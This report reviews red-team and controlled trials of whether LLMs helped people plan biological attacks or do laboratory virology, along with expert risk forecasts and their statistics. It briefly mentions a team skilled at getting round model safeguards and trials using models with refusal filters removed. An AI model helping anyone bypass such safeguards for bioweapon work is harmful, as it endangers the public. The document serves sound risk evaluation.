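The teams' accounts suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the model might have slowed them down. The experiment therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined models without safeguards.

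RAND also ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of either biology or LLMs, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Only four experts judged that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team seemed to owe its success more to careful reading of published research than to the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the choice of people probably mattered more than access to an LLM. With only one main team for each combination of scenario and tools, a few unusually able people in one group could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

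### The result that senators heard first

Casagrande had given the senators a different account of the same experiment seven weeks earlier. He told them that teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

The published scores only partly match this. Teams with LLM A scored higher on operations than the internet-only teams in three scenarios and equalled them in the fourth, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Comparing each team only with its counterpart in the same scenario, to account for differences in difficulty, gives a p-value of about 0.10. Teams with LLM B did slightly worse than the internet-only teams. Mouton and colleagues thought LLM A's advantage might be due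 to chance, since they had tested two models on two kinds of score and found an improvement in only one of the four comparisons.

The published material does not explain why the finding changed. The judges may have revised their scores after Casagrande saw them, he may have seen results for only some of the teams, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. He was close to the study, since Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 researchers who took part and two of the eight judges. But a senator who relied on his statement would have had to read RAND's report in January to learn that the finding had not held up.

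### OpenAI's trial of 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes a larger experiment with individuals instead of teams. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while those in the other group used the ordinary one.

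Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. Experts scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than biologists without it. Students with the model scored 0.25 higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness than students without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

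The special version may help explain why OpenAI saw larger gains than RAND, as OpenAI suggested, but the designs differed in too many other ways to be sure. The two studies were also not fully independent. Casagrande's company, Gryphon, wrote the tasks and scored the answers for OpenAI's trial, and Casagrande and Mądry both co-wrote the study. Gryphon had also taken part in RAND's exercise and in the red-teaming for Anthropic. That may simply reflect how few people had the expertise, but agreement between the three should count for less than it would if separate groups had done the work.

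### The correction that decided the result

Whether OpenAI's result was statistically significant depended on how many comparisons the company corrected for. It measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the work for each of five tasks in both groups, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 would be about 92%.

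OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the p-value must be below 0.001 instead of 0.05. This makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 improved scores on one task by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount relative to the usual spread between people. With 25 people in each group, the kind of test OpenAI used would detect the improvement about 54% of the time at the 0.05 threshold and about 8% at 0.001.

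OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that was the right test. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many measures with no clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI ran this study specifically to find out whether an LLM made people more accurate.

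Marcus had a good point about the purpose, but a single test is reliable only if the researchers choose it before they see the scores. OpenAI listed five measures without naming one as the most important. If it had picked total accuracy afterwards because that gave the clearest result, it would have brought back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Marcus proposed a new trial with more experts and one test announced in advance, which would have settled the argument.

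Some of his other evidence was weaker. He noted that biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it could have come out ahead on every one. He also cited a task on which four of the 25 biologists with the model reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If five of the 50 were going to reach that score anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance.

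### What a null result can rule out

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the study is too small to detect one. For LLM A, a rough calculation from RAND's published scores gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about −1.8 to +2.0 points. The average internet-only plan scored 3.5, close to the score RAND describes as a plan with "significant flaws". Two more points would have raised it to 5.5, between the scores for "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws". The results are therefore consistent with LLM A having made plans considerably better, considerably worse or no different.

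Combining both models' results narrows the range to between −1.2 and +0.8. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, but the scores varied so much that a true one-point improvement would have reached statistical significance only about half the time.

To show that a model is safe in this respect, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an improvement would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. Neither team could do this because nobody had established how large an improvement would be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its own study. It also noted that the usual statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be far worse in a test for catastrophic risk.

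Averages can also hide the people who matter most. If a model helped only one capable attacker in a hundred, the group's mean score would barely change, but Marcus argued that one malicious expert might be enough. An experiment with four teams or 25 people in each arm would probably not include such a person.

The null results are evidence against the most alarming claims about those models with their safeguards on, but not against a modest effect. A model that reliably turned poor planners into good ones would have raised RAND's scores by several points, and the experiment would very probably have detected that.

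Public summaries went further than the studies themselves. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But RAND's newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), described the study as suggesting that current LLMs "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state group. One article on OpenAI's trial was headlined *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, although people with GPT-4 had scored higher on average and OpenAI had called its finding inconclusive.

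Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued that both teams had overstated their conclusions, since RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only information gathering. He added that the same differences might have been statistically significant with more participants, and that a single score doesn't show why a plan failed. In OpenAI's trial, for example, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, even if they were correct. Two people with similar scores might therefore have been very different distances from success. Knowing where each went wrong could also show which safeguards would help.

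Walsh also objected that RAND had not named its models, so nobody could tell whether the findings applied to other models. He saw no easy answer to who should run such studies. A company that tests its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, but an independent institute may not get access to an unreleased model or to a version without safeguards, like the one OpenAI gave its biologists.

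### From a plan to a weapon

Even a large and significant improvement in either experiment would not have shown that AI could help someone make a weapon. Ng illustrated the point in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* by noting that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. RAND's report later cited this comparison. Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, said that most of the biologists he had consulted thought making a biological weapon would be hard even with AI. He wanted government agencies to list the steps and estimate the chance of success at each.

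The historical record partly supports him. Mouton and colleagues found 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, or about 0.02%, and the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI noted that such attacks remained rare even though dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and inferred that the main obstacle was more likely to be access to laboratories or skill in using them. If so, an improvement in written answers would change the overall risk very little.

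But attacks can also fail because the attackers lack knowledge. Mouton and colleagues attributed the failure of biological attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to its poor understanding of the bacterium it used, a gap that a good adviser might fill. In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that attackers need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that supposedly can't be learned from instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without formal training, though growing a living organism may require different skills.

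Researchers cannot tell which of these views is right from scores for written plans. They would have to watch people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024) that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had begun assessing in July 2024 how GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

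By 1 May 2024, without waiting for such evidence, four senators from both parties had called on Schumer's AI group to develop a framework for extreme risks, including biological ones, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer's AI working group* (2024). The two experiments were already becoming less relevant to new models by then. RAND had used LLMs from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. Developers have since replaced those systems with far more capable ones, so neither study can show how much a model can help an attacker in 2026.

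## The 2026 laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether someone who gets better answers from an AI model also gets further in a laboratory, which the planning studies of 2024 could not show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless biological tasks, about half of them with LLMs and the rest with only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded in either group that LLMs could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

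### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but the researchers blocked LLMs on their devices. The other 77 could use the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

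Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, participants had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In a fifth task, they measured a quantity of RNA. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

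Unlike the planning studies, the trial tested hands-on skill. Participants had to keep cells free of contamination, notice when something had gone wrong, guess why, and try again.

The researchers supplied much of what an attacker would have to arrange alone, including the materials and a fully equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, and the virus was of a type generally considered simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. Participants did not attempt any step that would follow production in a real attack, and they did not have to avoid police attention. The trial therefore covers only a few steps in the middle of a threat model, and only for novices working alone.

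### What the two groups achieved

The last column shows the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means the LLM group had the higher success rate.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
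| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The top row shows the main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began. Its figures represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The LLM group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant, since every interval includes 1. Growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and the LLM group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

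Results from the core tasks show how multiplying the success rates of separate steps can mislead. Participants could try to produce the virus only after they had succeeded with the cells, so anyone who produced it had completed two core tasks. If success with the virus had been unrelated to success with the DNA, about 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks (0.12 × 0.18). The actual figure was three times as high because the same few people tended to succeed with both the virus and the DNA.

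Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1 even though the LLM group did slightly worse on the core sequence, because the model also uses results from the separate tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

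They also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and found that for 21 of them, more people in the LLM group than in the other group had reached that step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 comparisons are far from independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

### How many people the trial needed

A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, the variance of the results is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the group without AI and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 in the group with it. To find how many people each group needs, a statistician divides the sum of the variances (0.1375) by the square of the difference between the rates (0.05² = 0.0025), which gives 55. The statistician then multiplies this by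 about 7.85, the multiplier for 80% power with the usual test, so each group needs about 430 people.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks whether LLMs help but not whether they hinder. This lowers the multiplier to about 6.2 and the requirement to about 340. The table gives approximate numbers for larger effects.

| Success rate with LLMs, if 5% succeed without | People per group, usual test | People per group, one-sided test |
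| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 430 | 340 |
| 15% | 140 | 110 |
| 20% | 70 | 60 |
| 25% | 50 | 40 |

With about 76 people in each group, the trial was large enough to detect a fourfold improvement but much too small to detect a doubling. Using the success rate they observed, Hong and colleagues similarly estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to about 17%.

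The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were harder than they had expected. For example, they had predicted that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did.

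Outsiders also expected higher success rates than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without LLMs and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%.

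The trial is strong evidence against effects that large. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better, which excludes both the 15-point gain in the median forecasts and the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. The interval just includes a doubling from 6.6%, which would be a gain of 6.6 points. A witness could accurately tell a committee that the trial found no large benefit from LLMs, but saying it found them to be no help would go too far.

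### Lack of skill or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that novices still lack the practical skill this work requires, which would mean that fears based on test scores were premature. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it did not help more of them complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text. Professional scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it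 helps them less in the laboratory.

The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to have stopped the rest. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). It also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

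The 41% may overstate how much better advice would have helped the other participants, because people who chose the right materials were probably more capable in general. Still, the pattern across tasks supports this explanation. LLMs seemed to help most with growing cells, even though people traditionally learn that skill by working beside someone experienced, which should make a text-based adviser least useful there. Participants had little trouble getting usable step-by-step instructions for it. The LLM group fell behind on assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choices that could be made at a computer, and the models often got those choices wrong.

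More than half of the internet group also grew the cells without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues, as Brent and McKelvey do, that inexperience is a weak barrier to an attacker. Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, which suggests that inexperience stops most novices but not all.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a model might have identified a problem from a photograph. But the people who used LLMs most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it is unclear whether more practice with them would have helped much.

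Some would also give weight to the result on growing cells, which narrowly missed significance, because overlooking a real effect could be very harmful if the eventual result is a pandemic. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). However, excluding dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The researchers also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so even if LLMs had no effect, the chance of at least one result as strong as p = 0.059 was up to about one in five. The intervals are a better reason for caution, because they are wide enough to include an improvement that would matter if many people attempted an attack.

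### Newer studies

Several later studies show what AI can do in biology, but none repeats the trial with newer models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet. This fits the idea that models help more with decisions than with manual lab work, though it doesn't show how many of those novices could have done the lab work.

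AI agents may also let people avoid some of the manual lab work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. One model, o4-mini, wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Participants in the novice trial also had access to o4-mini but had no robot, and five in six of the LLM group failed at their DNA task. A trial in which people work by hand may therefore underestimate what the same model could do for someone with automated equipment, although that person would first need access to it.

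Agents are weaker at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would struggle to provide that hint.

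Developers have mostly continued to test planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and confirmed a material improvement only for radiological ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small biological planning trial in which the developer Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet. This comparison shows whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, not how much help AI gives in total. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

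These studies give reasons to expect a larger effect from the models of late 2026, but they do not show how large it would be. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters again after the forecasters had learned the result, they expected only 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. If the forecasters are right and 5% succeed without LLMs, a trial would need about 2,200 people per group to detect the difference.

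### Trials take longer than model releases

Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, according to METR's account, which one of the trial's senior authors wrote. Developers released four leading models during the trial. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, so most of the models in it were at least that old by then.

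Testing before a release is much faster than the laboratory trial was. *SecureBio's GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable for one recent model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The 22 days between access and release were less than half the time the novices spent in the laboratory. SecureBio ran benchmarks in that time and found no distinct step change in biological capability, but nobody could have run a comparable laboratory trial.

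METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check each model in between. If every trial took as long to publish as this one, the latest results would still concern models about eight to 14 months old. METR also notes that the plan suits only models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, which excludes open-weight models.

A committee that wants current evidence could ask developers to run the models from the last trial and their newest ones on the same benchmarks. A small improvement would suggest that the trial was still a fair guide, and a large one would be a reason to commission another. Money need not be the main obstacle, since METR considers skilled staff harder to find. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost about $10.7 million, but the actual figure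 would probably be lower because METR says that most of the costs are fixed.

Some decisions depend less on the trial's result. The Decoder reported that in June 2026, technology leaders and others asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening is meant to stop attackers from obtaining materials, which the researchers in Cambridge gave to their participants. A legislator could accept that LLMs gave novices little help in 2025 and still support mandatory screening.

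## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The value of mandatory screening depends on how likely an epidemic is without it, which no laboratory trial can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated that likelihood. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but an OpenAI model did so within months of the survey.

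### The estimates and their spread

The institute asked about 13 capabilities that LLMs might gain and about measures that might offset the danger. The table gives the specialists' median answers to the questions that the institute reported most prominently. The last column assumes that the annual risk stays constant for ten years, although the forecasts cover only 2028. At 1.5% a year, for example, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

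| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| Same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's refusals). Major economies would also have to make DNA screening mandatory, with checks on customers as well as orders. Such screening was still voluntary in the United States in December 2025, when Pannu urged a House subcommittee to require it by law (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025).

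The forecasters behind these medians disagreed a great deal. When Parry and colleagues put a similar question to the 77 forecasters who also predicted the results of the novice trial, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less (at most one epidemic in 20,000 years) and a quarter answered 1% or more (at least one in 100 years). Their question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, and it covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

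When forecasts differ this much, the choice of average matters. If five forecasters say 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 1.3%. The median keeps one high forecast from dominating the result, but if each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide to how many deaths to expect.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast is an estimate that assumes some other event has happened. In the argument about AI and epidemics, it separates what researchers can find out, which is whether a model matches virologists on a test, from what somebody has to judge, which is how much that raises the risk. The judgement depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and on what stops them now. Two witnesses with very different estimates for 2028 may disagree only about what AI will be able to do, in which case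 a committee can wait for the test results.

The unconditional estimate of 0.3% is an average over futures with and without the AI capability. If *p* is the probability that AI has the capability and *r* is the risk if it does not, then 0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*. Since *r* cannot be negative, a forecaster who gave both medians must have thought the capability had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. Once it arrives, that forecaster's estimate should rise to the conditional 1.5%, even without any news about terrorists.

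But a conditional forecast does not show what causes the higher risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already doing badly. A forecaster could correctly expect a weak economy if that party wins, without believing that the party would weaken it. Similarly, an AI system that matches top virologists is probably also good at planning and at finding obscure information. The specialists' 1.5% may include the danger from all these abilities, so stopping models from giving virology advice might remove only part of that danger.

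### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists helped write because existing tests measured academic knowledge more than practical skill. According to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a typical question gives the virus, cells, conditions and timing of an experiment that went wrong and asks for the most likely problem. The writers looked for questions that a quick search couldn't answer. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures skills an attacker could use but doesn't ask about attacks.

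Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Models had improved quickly, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. The forecasters' threshold was harder to reach than the average virologist's score, because it required a model to match the best of five teams of virologists. The institute and SecureBio then tested such teams and found that o3 already matched a top-performing team.

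The low human scores reflect how hard the questions are, and do not mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories. In a laboratory they can look at the sample again, run a check and try a second explanation if the first is wrong. Each test question also includes the details that matter. A novice might not notice that the cells looked unhealthy, or might leave out the fact that would identify the fault when asking for help. The novice would then have to carry out the advice by hand, which few people in the 2025 trial managed from start to finish.

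Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full test, of which 172 require interpreting an image. Reflection tested its model on only the other 107, on which experts had scored 21.1%. A high score on those questions does not show that a model can recognise a problem from a photograph, which might be the easiest way for a novice to present it.

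Pannu told the House subcommittee that some LLMs now outperformed expert virologists on the test, and asked for a federal centre to track such results. She did not give a probability of an epidemic. The institute's estimate was 1.5%, but later evidence gives reasons not to treat that as the specialists' view of the current risk.

### What changed when the model passed

The o3 result dates from April 2025, at least five years before the median forecaster expected it. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. If the specialists had applied their own conditional forecast, their estimate for 2028 would have risen fivefold.

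Parry and colleagues began work on their survey in August 2025, four months after the o3 result, and their forecasters still gave a median of 0.3%. The forecasts may differ because the two groups were made up of different people, or because the later group took account of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had applied that summer. Passing the test may also have seemed more significant while it was hypothetical. People who imagine an AI system that equals top virologists may picture one that could guide a beginner through an entire project, and then find that the real one cannot.

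The forecasts seem steadier when they are conditional on what people can do in a laboratory. The specialists in the first survey gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The later group gave 1.3% if half of the novices in a repeat of the trial completed its core tasks. These answers are much closer than those based on the written test, though the two conditions aren't identical and the same institute wrote both surveys.

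The later group also considered a smaller effect, in which 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of those without. In that case, the median risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success would therefore only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker must also obtain materials, avoid the police and want to cause an epidemic. Congress could pay for the repeat trial to find out whether LLMs have this effect.

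When 65 of the forecasters learned the actual results of the 2025 trial, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so some of this agreement may have come from conformity rather than the evidence.

### Expected deaths, and an error of ten times

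To compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost, a committee can multiply the reduction in risk by the number of deaths. In the influenza scenario in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, safeguards reduce the forecast yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%. They therefore prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000). The abstract omits the 1.25% figure and gives 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario from the 0.4%. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would wrongly give 1,100 deaths.

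The true figure could be much higher, because 100,000 deaths is only the minimum. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimated deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, again an increase of 0.85 percentage points, but he estimates the expected harm at 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

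Righetti's model also shows why risk may grow more slowly than ability. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and he assumes they are less likely to try. His 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six of them specialists and five superforecasters, gave a lower median estimate of 0.6%.

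The next table shows how the influenza scenario changes if the specialists' estimates are ten times too high or too low. The last row uses Righetti's figures, which imply a value of about $8.3 million for each death prevented.

| | True risk a tenth as high | As forecast | True risk ten times as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly risk without safeguards | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Yearly risk with safeguards | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
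| Ten-year risk without safeguards | 1.2% | 12% | 74% |
| Ten-year risk with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |
| Expected deaths prevented a year, at least | 85 | 850 | 8,500 |
| Value of preventing them | $0.7 billion | $7 billion | $71 billion |

Safeguards that cost $2 billion a year would be worth the money in the middle and right-hand columns but not in the left-hand one. An error of this size is quite possible, since at least a quarter of the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues gave an estimate that was one-sixtieth of the median or less.

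All these figures also assume that AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. If that has only a 10% chance of being true in a given year, a committee would count 85 deaths instead of 850, then add any benefit from safeguards in the other 90% of cases. Screening would have some benefit in those cases because it also obstructs attackers who do not use AI.

### Checking the forecasters

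As with nuclear terrorism, there is no past frequency to check these estimates against, and the outcome in 2028 will add little evidence of their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will score 0.000009 and 0.000225, both almost perfect even though the second forecast is five times the first.

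A committee can check how well epidemic forecasters predict more common events. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who did best on 12 questions about the novice trial. Their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and it fell to 0.10% after they learned the trial's results. This is a reason to give the lower estimates slightly more weight, though the group is small and predicting laboratory results is a different skill from predicting terrorism.

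The choice of participants may have pushed the estimates up. The institute recruited some of its specialists from biosecurity think tanks and from workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who consider the danger negligible are less likely to be in these groups. But the institute also recruited heads of leading molecular biology laboratories. It chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments, and they gave similar answers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts considered human-caused biological events less likely to lead to catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

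### The record on AI progress

The five-year error in forecasting the virology result fits a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

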